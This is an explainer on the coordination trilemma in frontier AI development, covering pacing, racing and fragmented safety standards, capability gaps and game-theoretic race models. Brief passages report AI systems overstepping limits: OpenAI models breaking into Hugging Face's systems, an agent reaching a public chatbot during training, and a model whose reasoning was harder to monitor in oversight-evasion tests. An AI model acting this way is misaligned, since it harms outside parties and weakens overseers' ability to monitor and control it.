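# The coordination trilemma in AI development: slow down, race, or work under divergent standards

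## The three options and who chooses among them

The coordination trilemma in AI development is the argument that the companies building the most capable AI systems, and the governments that regulate them, have three options, each with significant drawbacks. They can develop more slowly and carefully, race without coordinating, or work under safety standards that differ by company and country. This three-part form is a reconstruction, because executives, officials and researchers have mostly argued the parts separately.

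On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and its president Greg Brockman wrote in *People must remain in control of the future* that they want to keep building smarter AI and also to limit how capable it becomes relative to people. According to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*, they added that OpenAI often makes safety decisions without knowing whether other labs follow comparable standards. They gave the example of September 2026, when OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models to do safety and security work, at what it called a real competitive cost. How much the pause hurt OpenAI's competitive position depended on what rivals did in the meantime, which OpenAI could not know when it decided to pause. OpenAI proposes shared standards as a remedy.

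### Slowing, racing and fragmented standards

A frontier developer, such as OpenAI, is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. When a frontier developer slows down, it lengthens the time between capability gains and uses the extra time for safety work. This is usually called pacing. *We Must Pace the Frontier*, by Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei (2026), describes it as slowing progress so that risk prevention has time to keep up.

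Pacing differs from a pause, in which development stops. Connor Martin, in *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, attributes the preference for pacing to a kind of fatalism in the industry. On this view, somebody will build the technology sooner or later, so an indefinite pause is impractical, but slowing down a little might leave time to get the safeguards right. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, gives other reasons. He thinks a pause would risk letting authoritarian states build powerful AI first, expects great benefits from the technology, and believes that developers can build it safely.

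Anthropic, for example, moved the start of training for its next model from November 2026 to January 2027, a delay of at least six weeks, to strengthen security and alignment (the work of making a model behave as its developers intend). La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* adds that the company moved more than 100 employees from its main capability teams to alignment and security, and that Amodei denied that a security incident had prompted the delay.

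Racing means developing as fast as money, chips and staff allow, with no agreement on pace. Google is probably the nearest current example. It released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November 2026, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). This is weak evidence of racing, because quick releases don't show that Google skipped any safety work, and Martin says Google's leaders agreed within a day with Amodei's September call for pacing. Outsiders mostly have to infer racing from behaviour, because developers have little reason to admit to it.

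Under fragmented standards, every developer may follow some safety requirements, but the requirements differ between companies, states or countries. For example, the blogger thezvi points out in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic wrote one framework to satisfy SB 53, a Californian law on frontier AI, and keeps its own Responsible Scaling Policy alongside it. He takes this as proof that Anthropic will write one document for the law and another that it actually means to follow. A kinder reading is that the company's own policy covers things the law leaves out. A Californian rival must satisfy SB 53 but does not have to follow Anthropic's policy, and a developer that operates only in China does not have to follow either.

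### From training to release

A slowdown could affect several stages of a frontier developer's work. In pretraining, the developer uses very large numbers of chips to train a new model to predict enormous amounts of text and other data. In post-training, staff train the model further on examples, ratings and tasks with checkable answers, so that it follows instructions, uses tools and writes working code. They then test it for dangerous abilities and bad behaviour, build safeguards around it, use it inside the company and release it, often in steps.

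Zilan Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* cites estimates by the research firm SemiAnalysis of how OpenAI and Anthropic, taken together, divide their computing power. Post-training's share was about 5% in early 2024 and is projected to reach 55% by late 2026, while pretraining's share falls from 67% to 7%. A rule that covered only large pretraining runs would therefore miss most of the computing that now goes into making a model capable.

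Safety work takes time at every stage. Security has to be in place before pretraining, because anyone who steals a model's weights (the numbers that hold what it has learned) can run it without the developer's safeguards. Alignment work happens during training. Testing comes afterwards, and a bad result can mean more training. Protection against misuse has to be ready by release, and Anthropic has put new frontier releases on hold until it gets better at flagging misuse, according to Freedom Bunker. OpenAI and Anthropic often keep their most capable models for internal use for months, according to ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, so a rule that delays public release does not by itself reduce risks inside the company.

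Developers publish frontier safety policies, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, that set out which safeguards they will apply at each level of model capability. A developer typically names the dangers it takes most seriously, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, and sets a capability threshold for each. It also describes the tests that would show a model has crossed a threshold, the safeguards it will then require, and who in the company decides. But each developer can rewrite its own policy, and its thresholds may differ from those of other companies.

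Recursive self-improvement, which means using AI systems to build more capable successors that then do the same, could shorten the whole sequence. A limited form already exists. Anthropic's model, Claude, writes more than 80% of the code that the company merges into its systems, according to Freedom Bunker. Amodei thinks AI cannot yet build its own successor without people but may be able to in the near future.

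This worries people who do safety testing because new models could arrive faster than they can be tested. Suppose, for illustration, that a new generation takes six months to develop and each model cuts the time needed for the next by a third. The first four generations then take 6, 4, 2.7 and 1.8 months, and even an endless series of generations would take only 6 / (1 − 2/3) = 18 months in total. If proper testing takes two months, it fills a third of the first cycle and takes longer than the entire fourth. This isn't a forecast, because chip shortages and experiments that can't be hurried slow real research.

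A waiting period is meant to break that pattern. It is a required delay before a developer may use a new model to help build more capable ones. Anthropic now imposes 14 days on itself, with an exemption for safety work, and Amodei wants Congress to require 60 to 90 days. Adding two months to each cycle in the example gives 8, 6, 4.7 and 3.8 months, and the cycles level off towards two months instead of shrinking to nothing. (This assumes that only the newest model can build the next one. If people and older models carry on in the meantime, the wait slows things less.)

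### How far apart the developers are

How much a developer loses by delaying depends on how far behind its competitors are. Freedom Bunker reports Amodei's estimate that leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. He has a stake in the matter, so an outside measure is useful.

Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many tests into a single Capabilities Index, on which OpenAI's GPT-5 scores 150. It found that the top score rose by 14 points a year after September 2024. The table uses that rate to convert gaps in points into rough gaps in months for leading models released by May 2026.

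| Developer | Model | Index score | Months behind the top score, at 14 points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | 159.4 | – |
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 156.6 | 2.3 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.7 | 156.2 | 2.7 |
| Meta | Muse Spark | 155.1 | 3.6 |
| Moonshot (China) | Kimi K2.6 | 151.6 | 6.6 |
| Alibaba (China) | Qwen 3.6 Max (Preview) | 150.2 | 7.9 |

These figures fit Amodei's estimate. The order of the American companies is uncertain because the error ranges around their scores overlap. The order has also changed since then, and by late November 2026 an Anthropic model led a different ranking, the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index.

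Most estimates put China about half a year behind. Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months between 2023 and December 2025, with a range of four to fourteen months. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* put the gap at six and a half months on 1 December 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, from 27 November, reports that the gap may widen to nine months as the United States tightens its rules on renting chips to Chinese companies and American developers make their models harder to copy.

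Some reports describe a much closer race, but the evidence better supports an American lead of about half a year. Business Today (2026) quoted Stanford University's AI Index, which judged the gap "effectively closed", with Anthropic's best model ahead by just 2.7% in March 2026. El Financiero's *La IA china acorta distancias* (2026) described Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July, as practically equal to Anthropic's most advanced model at a fraction of the cost. But a small gap in scores can still mean a lag of months. Kimi K2.6 scored within 5% of GPT-5.5 Pro on Epoch AI's index and was still more than six months behind. By late November, Tom's Hardware reported, the best Chinese model scored 47 on the Artificial Analysis index against 65 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, though a recent change of method had put the Chinese models slightly further behind.

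The American lead may be longer than that half-year. ChinaTalk adds roughly two months for the time that American developers keep finished models in-house. It also estimates that China would be 13 to 14 months behind if its developers could not build on American work, for instance by training on the outputs of American models (distillation). If so, Chinese progress depends partly on American progress.

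The last gap is between closed models, which stay on the developer's servers, and open-weight models, which anyone can download. It matters for a slowdown because developers can't recall weights once people have copied them. In a piece of 29 May 2026 listed among Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, Edwards and Emberson put the average lag since January at four months, or 8 index points. But at a rate of 14 points a year, 8 points would take nearly seven months. scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* gives a likely reason for such mismatches. Models arrive in jumps, so matching a lagging model to the nearest earlier one gives a different answer from fitting a smooth line. Any of these gap estimates could be off by a couple of months.

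With that caution, Anthropic's six weeks equal about half of a typical gap between American rivals and about a fifth of the American lead over China. So the same delay is a serious setback against OpenAI or Google and a fairly minor one against Moonshot, though not everyone would call losing a fifth of the lead minor. 80,000 Hours quotes David Sacks, formerly President Trump's adviser on AI, as arguing that with a lead of six to nine months "every month counts". Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead would be far enough to slow down, and nobody seemed to have a clear answer.

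### Who chooses

Nobody can pick one of the three options for the whole field. Anthropic could postpone its own training run, but not Google's. Martin thinks the companies see themselves as being in a kind of prisoner's dilemma, in which no company wants to slow down without some assurance that its rivals won't take advantage. Investors add to the pressure not to slow down, since Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing in September to sell shares to the public at valuations above a trillion dollars. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial racing is dangerous but asks whether the industry should be allowed to police itself, given that he thinks Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow.

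A government can bind every developer within its borders. If an American law made OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all wait the same 60 days, they would stay in roughly the same order, and each would have less reason to hurry because of a rival two months behind. The law would not bind Moonshot, and Amodei accepts this limit in a passage that Qian quotes, saying that democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead. Letting officials choose also draws criticism. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, complained that Amodei spends pages on aligning AI and none on aligning the regulators who would hold the off switch, Freedom Bunker reported.

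Rules that apply to every developer require agreement among several governments, in practice including at least the United States and China. Under Amodei's plan, companies would admit outside evaluators, democratic governments and industry would jointly govern the pace of development, and the United States would seek to coordinate with China on safety while keeping its controls on chip exports. The two countries have taken steps towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents. Agreeing on the pace of development is much harder, and in October 2026 El Financiero judged that neither the Trump administration nor Beijing seemed ready to slow down.

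Fragmented standards need no such agreement, and nobody has to choose them. They arise when each company and government sets its own rules, which is roughly the situation Altman and Brockman described.

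## The argument, premise by premise

The claim that every option is costly rests on several smaller claims, and they are not equally secure. Set out in order, the argument is:

1. Safety work takes time that a developer could otherwise spend making its models more capable.
2. A developer that takes this time while its rivals do not will lose ground to them.
3. Common standards, meaning safety requirements that apply in the same form to all competing developers, would remove that loss, but they are hard to obtain.
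4. Rules that cover only some developers or some countries leave gaps, and they make developers duplicate work.
5. Developers and governments have no other option.

The conclusion is that whatever they do, they pay a significant price.

The five premises don't include the claim that racing is dangerous. Skipping safety work only matters if that work would have prevented harm, so the argument also needs the premise that powerful AI built in a hurry is likely to do serious damage. People who make the argument usually take this for granted, but someone who thinks the risks are small can accept all five premises and still decide that racing is the best choice.

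The premises about time, lost ground, common standards and partial rules are empirical, so evidence could disprove any of them. The claim that there is no other option is mostly a matter of logic, since one overlooked option would refute it. The conclusion also contains a value judgement. Losing ground is bad for a company's shareholders, but it is bad for everyone else only if the companies that overtake it are less careful.

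### How well the empirical premises hold up

Safety work uses up resources, but it doesn't delay everything else a company does. Anthropic's smaller research projects continue while it delays its next big training run, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). So a six-week delay to one training run need not put the whole company six weeks behind, although Anthropic also loses the capability work that the staff it moved to safety would have done.

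The premise about lost ground has wide support in the industry. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported on the mood after OpenAI's models broke into the systems of the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July. Altman said the breach had forced OpenAI to pause its own training, and later said that developers may have to pace AI to give society time to adapt. Leo Gao, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, argued that developers must coordinate to slow down if people are to survive.

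Sebastian Mallaby, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, makes a stronger claim in the Council's *The AI Trilemma + Open-Weight Proliferation + the “Singularity Delusion”*, a conversation recorded in June 2026. He thinks no single lab can change the outcome by restraining itself, even if it is willing to lose ground for the sake of safety. If Google gave up on AI tomorrow, he argues, others would carry on.

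OpenAI argues that shared standards would let everyone keep building more capable models without putting the more careful developers at a disadvantage, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). But the same rule can burden some companies more than others. In Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, a group that campaigns against monopoly, accepts that many people in the industry sincerely worry about safety, but points out that OpenAI and Anthropic are vulnerable to cheaper competitors. If a rule held those competitors back, it would not only offset the disadvantage of being careful but also give the large American companies an advantage.

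Commentators also disagree about why common standards are hard to get. In June 2026, Amodei described the policy apparatus as slow and rickety, and worried that even the early steps were at least a year behind the technology. Mallaby thinks the formula is fairly simple and that political will has been missing. He wants a federal body with compulsory powers to test frontier models before release, much as American regulators check aircraft and medicines, and he argues that the computing clusters used for training are too large to hide. If he is right, a bad enough accident could quickly create the political will. But his formula would bind only the United States, and he accepts that an effective slowdown would probably also need China's agreement.

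American privacy law is a useful comparison for partial rules, because states have passed their own laws in the absence of a federal statute. Mathias Risse of Harvard writes in *A Commentary on Why Global AI Governance is Failing Human Rights* that these state laws set different standards, leave large categories of data uncovered and are easier for big companies to navigate than for small ones. Frontier developers are mostly big companies, so duplicated paperwork may burden them less than it would a start-up.

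A law can close gaps without removing duplication. Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum and leave states free, in most areas, to go further. That would close the gaps below the federal minimum inside the United States, but a developer might still have to satisfy several stricter state laws as well.

### Two meanings of "trilemma"

The word "trilemma" has two common meanings. The older one is a choice between three bad options. The other is a set of three good things of which people can have only two.

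Chris Brummer and Yesha Yadav's innovation trilemma is a clear example of a choice among three goods. They argue that financial regulators want clear rules, honest and stable markets, and innovation, but can achieve at most two. Clear rules that keep markets safe tend to be broad bans, which discourage innovation. Simple rules that leave room for innovation allow more risk. Regulators who want both innovation and safety end up with complicated rules and exemptions.

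The coordination trilemma fits poorly into the pattern where each option secures two of three goods and gives up the third. Suppose the goods are speed, safety and common rules. A developer that races without coordinating gets only speed, and one that slows down alone gets only safety. It makes more sense to read the argument in the older way, as a choice among three flawed options.

The trilemma works better with a different set of goods: safety, keeping up with rivals, and freedom to set one's own rules. A developer that races keeps up and stays free, one that slows alone is safer and stays free, and developers under common standards can be safe and keep up with each other but lose their freedom. This is a true trilemma because each option secures only two of the three goods. But fragmented standards are not a separate option in it, so it is a different argument from the one about slowing,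 racing and divergence.

### Is the list complete?

A simple way to test the trilemma is to ask separately how fast developers go and whether they all follow the same rules, since the three options combine these questions.

| | Common standards | Separate standards |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | All developers slow down under the same rule, such as a compulsory waiting period | One developer slows down while the others carry on |
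| Fast | All developers meet the same safety requirements and otherwise go as fast as they like | Each developer goes as fast as it can under its own policy and whatever law applies to it |

Of the three options, only racing matches a single cell of this table, the bottom right. Slowing down covers the whole top row, and fragmented standards cover the whole right-hand column, which includes racing. The trilemma leaves out fast development under common standards.

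The columns also depend on which developers are being considered, since an American law would be a common standard for OpenAI and Google but not for OpenAI and Moonshot.

AI developers could move fast under common standards, roughly as aircraft makers already do. Aircraft makers compete on price and performance, while regulators hold them all to the same safety requirements. Under a similar proposal from OpenAI, a developer whose model is about to cross a set capability threshold would have to show that its safeguards are good enough before continuing.

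How fast developers could go would depend on what they were required to demonstrate. OpenAI wants the requirements at the first threshold to focus on whether people can monitor what the model is doing, which it has found gets harder as models improve. Its own GPT-6 Astra illustrates how this could delay a developer. Tom's Hardware reports that in one of OpenAI's internal safety tests, misaligned outcomes fell from 18.8% with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol to 3.4% with Astra. Yet Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor when OpenAI tested its ability to evade oversight. A developer with such a model might have to wait until it found a remedy, even if the model behaved well in most tests.

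This option is viable, but development stays fast only while safeguards improve about as quickly as capabilities. When safeguards fall behind, a strict standard slows everyone down and a lax one lets unsafe models through.

It also needs a metric that every company trusts. OpenAI suggests perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, alongside other tests. InfoCom, citing TechCrunch, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki admits the figures are hard to compare between labs and miss improvements from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders can't verify OpenAI's published figures, and its proposal leaves open who would enforce the limits.

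One of the five principles in Amodei's plan is very close to this. It would let the authorities block the training or use of a model whose safeguards don't match its capabilities. The main difference is his 60-to-90-day wait, which would apply after any large jump in capability, however good the safeguards were. OpenAI and Anthropic differ less on this point than the labels "fast" and "slow" suggest.

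**Slow alone.** Anthropic is slowing down alone for now, and says it will postpone its training run again if its safety and security work isn't good enough by January. Amodei believes acting alone can change what other companies do, through what he calls a "Race to the Top". When recruits tell him they chose Anthropic for some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that after a few such messages, those companies nearly always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the press can have a similar effect.

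If this works, it undermines Mallaby's claim that one lab's restraint achieves nothing, and offers a way to reach common standards without a law. But the evidence is mostly Amodei's account of his own company, and a practice that helps with hiring may be much easier to copy than a six-week delay. He concedes that the approach works best for the company in the lead, and that leading speeds up the whole field.

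He does not treat it as a replacement for law either. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports his argument that a single company backing out of its voluntary commitments is enough to put the public at risk.

Developers sometimes have selfish reasons to slow down, too. According to InfoCom, TechCrunch linked OpenAI's September pause to a series of security incidents, including one in which an AI agent reached a public chatbot during a training task. Failing to control its own systems is a problem for a company whatever its rivals do, so this kind of slowing needs no coordination. But a company acting in its own interest will do far less than is needed to cover the risks to everyone else.

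**Slow under common standards.** In July 2026, employees of the leading labs signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, counts 1,224 signatories and notes that both OpenAI and Anthropic have endorsed the statement. The signatories, including Amodei, Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, asked the American government to help build the tools for slowing AI down in case that ever becomes necessary (Fortune, 2026). This suggests that many people at competing companies would accept restraint if it applied to everyone. However, they were asking for the ability to slow down, which is easier to sign up to than a commitment to do it.

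Some proposals are not in the table. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban superintelligent AI permanently, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). Mallaby recalls an early hope that a single lab would build the technology on behalf of humanity and, with no competitors, could test each model as slowly as it liked. A government could also try to deter a rival state from building dangerous systems instead of agreeing on rules with it. These options all have obvious difficulties, but they exist, so the premise that there are no others is false as stated. The argument would still work with the weaker premise that every other option also has serious drawbacks or is hard to achieve.

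### Can a developer do all three at once?

OpenAI came close to slowing down, racing and working under divergent standards all at once in September 2026, when it launched GPT-6 Astra in the same month as its training pause. It was also subject to Californian law, European law and its own safety policy, which set different requirements. Launching a product doesn't prove that a company is racing, but it shows that a company can keep selling products while it pauses training.

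The options therefore exclude each other only within a single decision. For example, a training run can't start in both November and January. But a company makes many such decisions, at different stages and in different markets, and can be cautious in one while hurrying in another.

At worst, a developer that does this loses ground on the delayed run, takes risks with the products it rushes and repeats its compliance work for each regulator, all at once. At best, it slows down only where the danger is greatest and earns money elsewhere. Anthropic's 14-day wait follows the second approach, because it holds back research on more capable successors but not safety research. How much a developer loses depends a good deal on how well it picks the stage at which to slow down.

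### Other AI trilemmas

Several other arguments about AI go by the same name, and most of them concern goals. In *Time* magazine in 2023, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Daniel Privitera, who directs a centre for AI risk, discussed a supposed choice between progress, safety and democratic participation, a framework they credit to the Collective Intelligence Project. Rushing ahead increases the risk of accidents and misuse. Restricting access for safety can concentrate power in a few companies, while giving everyone access can put dangerous tools within reach of people who would misuse them.

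Bengio and Privitera think this is a false choice. They argue that governments can serve all three goals by funding useful applications and research on trustworthy AI, putting oversight under democratic control and monitoring who uses AI chips. The objection does not transfer easily to the coordination trilemma. Their plan also includes licences for developers and a minimum of binding rules for the whole world, so it relies partly on common rules, which are hard to obtain according to the coordination trilemma.

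Mallaby's own AI trilemma, set out in an essay for *Foreign Affairs*, concerns a single government. American policymakers want to stay ahead of China, calm an anxious public and keep innovation alive, and he says these aims partly conflict. Much of that conflict would remain if the United States had only one AI company, whereas the coordination trilemma is about how competitors affect each other. Mallaby also thinks Washington worries too much about its lead and not enough about dangerous models spreading to criminals and terrorists. He would ease some of the pressure on China's chip supply in return for an agreement with Beijing.

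Risse compares whole systems of regulation and argues that AI rules protect human rights only where a government can enforce them, has the technology within its reach and is firmly committed to those rights. China lacks the commitment, the United States has the technology but governs it weakly, and the European Union builds little frontier AI. The economist Piergiuseppe Fortunato's *Democracy, Control, or Competitiveness* (Social Europe, 2026) describes a similar pattern with public control, democratic accountability and competitiveness.

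Neither Risse nor Fortunato claims that the three goals are incompatible. Risse says that a government could in principle meet all his conditions, and keeps the word "trilemma" partly because the present arrangement is stable and other countries have to position themselves within it. Fortunato favors the view that the trade-off results from political choices rather than from the technology itself. Their caution is sensible, because the failure of three governments to meet all three goals does not prove that no government could. Nobody has yet shown that common standards are impossible either.

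People who work on AI governance also compare three global strategies. In cooperative development, several developers and countries keep building AI under shared safeguards and prioritize defensive uses. In the strategic advantage approach, a country tries to build advanced, aligned AI before its adversaries do. A global moratorium stops or sharply slows work above a certain capability level.

Which strategy looks best depends mainly on how hard alignment is and how soon AI could transform the world. If that transformation is more than 20 years away, cooperation looks best even when alignment is hard, because there is time to work on it. With less time and moderately difficult alignment, the case for strategic advantage gets stronger, especially if rivals refuse to cooperate. If alignment is close to impossible, it hardly matters who wins, since the winner would also lose control of its AI.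 A moratorium then becomes the best choice, unless the transformation is decades away.

These rankings are judgements, and they assume that each strategy is feasible, which is a strong assumption for a moratorium. A failed attempt at a moratorium could be worse than no attempt, because if only the most careful developers slowed down, the least careful would move towards the front.

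## Why a developer that slows down alone may lose

Suppose two developers are competing for a prize worth 100, and each can either take care or race. A catastrophe would destroy the prize, and each developer would lose a further amount, L. The numbers are illustrative.

If both developers take care, there is no catastrophe and each has an even chance of winning the prize, so each can expect 50. If both race, there is a 20% chance of catastrophe, and each can expect 40 − 0.2L. If only one races, the chance of catastrophe is 15%. If catastrophe is avoided, the racer has a 90% chance of winning, so it can expect 0.85 × 90 − 0.15L = 76.5 − 0.15L, while its careful rival can expect 8.5 − 0.15L. The table shows what a developer can expect from each choice.

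| | Rival takes care | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Developer takes care | 50 | 8.5 − 0.15L |
| Developer races | 76.5 − 0.15L | 40 − 0.2L |

Against a careful rival, racing is the better choice if 76.5 − 0.15L is more than 50, which is true when L is below about 177. Against a racing rival, it is the better choice if 40 − 0.2L is more than 8.5 − 0.15L, which is true when L is below 630. The second threshold is much higher because most of the danger comes from the rival. Taking care only cuts the risk from 20% to 15%, and the developer gives up most of its chance of the prize.

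When L is below 177, the developers face a prisoner's dilemma: each does better by racing whatever the rival does, although both prefer mutual care to mutual racing. With L at 100, for example, mutual care gives each developer 50 and mutual racing gives each 20, but a developer facing a careful rival can get 61.5 by racing. Promises won't hold because each side gains by breaking them, so somebody has to change the payoffs. A fine for racing of more than 11.5 would make care the better choice against a careful rival, and a fine of more than 26.5 would make it the better choice against a racing rival too.

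When L is between 177 and 630, the developers are in an assurance game (or stag hunt), where each prefers to take care if it is confident that the other will too. No fine is necessary, but each needs evidence about what the other is doing. A developer should take care if it thinks the chance that its rival will is at least 86% when L is 200, 47% when L is 300, and 12% when L is 500. Inspections could therefore be enough to sustain an agreement, and they matter most when L is near the bottom of the range.

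When the danger is above 630, a developer does best by taking care even if its rival races. Both developers would therefore take care without an agreement, as long as they had good evidence that the danger was that large.

Each developer's choice depends on how large it believes the loss L would be and how much of that loss it cares about. A company can't lose more than everything it has, so one that cares only about profit might set L at 100 or less, even if the damage to the public would be thousands of times greater. A government that counts its citizens' lives should set L much higher. Companies could therefore be in a prisoner's dilemma while their governments are in an assurance game.

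Disagreement about the danger can also lead both developers to race. If one puts L at 100 and the other at 300, the less worried developer will race whatever the other does. The more worried one knows this and races too, although it would have taken care if its rival had shared its view.

*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a forum post from 2026, gives a rule of thumb for when the race stops being a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose W is the value of winning, D is the harm from a catastrophe, and p is the probability that an AI built in a race causes one. Building it while the rival holds back is worthwhile only if p is less than W / (W + D). The game therefore stops being a prisoner's dilemma at a 50% risk if a catastrophe is as bad as winning is good, at 10% if it is nine times as bad, and at 1% if it is 99 times as bad.

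The post's title is overstated, because the race is still a prisoner's dilemma for anyone whose estimates fall below the threshold, a point conceded in a footnote. Under the post's assumption that a second racer adds nothing to the risk, holding back alone is never the best choice unless catastrophe is certain. In the worked example, a second racer does add to the risk, so a developer might rationally slow down alone.

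### More teams, more enmity, more knowledge

There are more than two real developers, and each can choose how careful to be. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) model a race between n teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

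A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team succeeds, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster. When μ is large, skill matters more than cutting corners.

In equilibrium, no team can do better by changing its level of safety. In the case that is simplest to calculate, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety by a small ε, its chance of winning rises by about ε/μ, and winning in place of a rival is worth s × e. The cut also raises the chance of disaster by ε if the team wins, which happens one time in n. These effects balance when se/μ = 1/n, so each team chooses s = μ/(en). If μ is at least en, every team chooses full safety.

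Armstrong and his co-authors also solve the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With μ set at 1.5, their formulas give the following chances of disaster.

| | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 70% | 75% | 75% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 33% | 30% |

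Less enmity always makes the race safer, and more teams usually make it more dangerous. However, extra teams can reduce the risk if each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal, because only weak teams then gamble and a weak team is unlikely to beat many others. Knowledge of capability can make the race more dangerous, since a team that knows it is weak has a reason to gamble, as does a leader that can see a rival close behind. Even so, knowing everyone's capability can be slightly safer than knowing only one's own, as the bottom row shows.

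These percentages are not forecasts. In the model, a disaster is also never worse for a team than the success of a rival it hates, so at maximum enmity a team that expects to lose has nothing to fear from a disaster. Anyone who thinks a disaster could mean human extinction will find this assumption hard to accept.

### When a catastrophe costs more than the prize

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) drops that restriction. The preprint has not been peer reviewed and comes mainly from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence before it is safe. In the model, two states each choose whether to pause or race towards AI that greatly exceeds people at almost all economically useful thinking. A racing state that wins has a 15% chance of losing control of its AI.

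The result depends on four parameters:

- the frontrunner's lead over the laggard;
- the winner's advantage, W, which runs from 0 to 1 (winner takes all);
- the cost of uncontrolled AI, C, on a scale where a safe win is worth 1;
- technological uncertainty, σ.

There are four possible outcomes. In "Safe Harmony" both states pause, and in "Preemption" both race. "Trust" is the assurance game. In "Subversion" the frontrunner pauses while the laggard races.

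A state races against a pausing rival if C is below (W / 0.15) × (1 − exp(−0.15/σ)) × q − 1, where q is its chance of losing if both pause. For evenly matched states with W = 1 and σ = 0.1, this threshold is 1.6. A similar formula gives 8.9 as the value of C above which a state pauses even if its rival races. Between these thresholds, a state pauses only if it is assured that its rival will too. If victory is less decisive, with W at 0.7, the lower threshold drops to 0.8, which makes restraint much easier. Doubling σ has nearly the same effect.

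Subversion requires a large lead. When C is between about 1.4 and 3.6, a frontrunner that would win 88% of the time if both states paused does better to pause even though the laggard races, and it still wins 62% of the time. So slowing down alone can be rational for a developer that is far enough ahead.

Aditya Sinha, in The New Indian Express, argues that Amodei's September essay is a plan for this situation. Amodei assumes that China won't stop and asks for tighter chip controls, whereas in the model the laggard stops racing only when it becomes more afraid of a catastrophe. The formulas support Sinha, and a bigger lead even makes the laggard less willing to pause, though it also makes the laggard less likely to win. If the frontrunner's chance of winning under a mutual pause rises from 88% to 95%, a racing laggard's chance falls from 38% to 19%, and the risk of catastrophe falls from 5.7%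 to 2.9%. Chip controls could therefore reduce the danger without making an agreement more likely.

The model supports a moratorium less strongly than Roussel and colleagues suggest. When both states pause, one of them still wins the full prize without any risk, so "pausing" here means developing AI with perfect safety. In their equations, σ measures how much luck decides the winner. They describe it as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, but the equations assume that somebody always builds it.

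They argue that states increasingly see losing control as harmful, citing open letters, polls and the AI safety summits, mostly from 2023 and 2024. More recent evidence is mixed. Sinha reports that President Trump called fear of AI a "hoax" within three days of Amodei's essay.

Dasdan (2025), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, is much more pessimistic. He lists five conditions that together make a coordination failure very hard to escape:

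- many independent actors;
- choices that harm others;
- a payoff from defecting whatever the others do;
- a better outcome for everyone if all cooperate;
- agreements that are difficult to enforce.

He thinks AI development meets all five. He also thinks it is harder to control than nuclear weapons, partly because it is difficult to verify, cheaper to enter and useful to both armies and businesses.

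Dasdan disagrees with Roussel and colleagues over whether racing is always the better choice. He assumes that it is, and so treats AI development as a prisoner's dilemma. As evidence he cites the war in Ukraine, where both sides went from using dozens of drones a month to thousands within two years. This shows how quickly an arms race can escalate, but drones don't threaten to destroy the army that launches them, so it is weak evidence about a technology that might destroy its own users. His paper is also preliminary, has a single author, and was written with AI assistance.

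### When regulating a race helps and when it harms

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) finds that safety rules can leave developers worse off. In its model, developers move towards a final prize in many small steps. Unsafe developers go s times as fast as safe ones and don't pay for precautions, but with probability p they suffer a setback that wipes out their earnings. Over time, developers tend to copy whichever strategy earns more.

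If the prize is close and much larger than anything developers can earn along the way, they do better as a group by all being safe if p is more than 1 − 1/s. Going s times as fast multiplies their earnings by s, but setbacks leave them with only 1 − p of the total. Safe behaviour spreads without outside pressure only if p is above a higher threshold, 1 − 1/(3s), because an unsafe developer can take the whole prize from a safe one.

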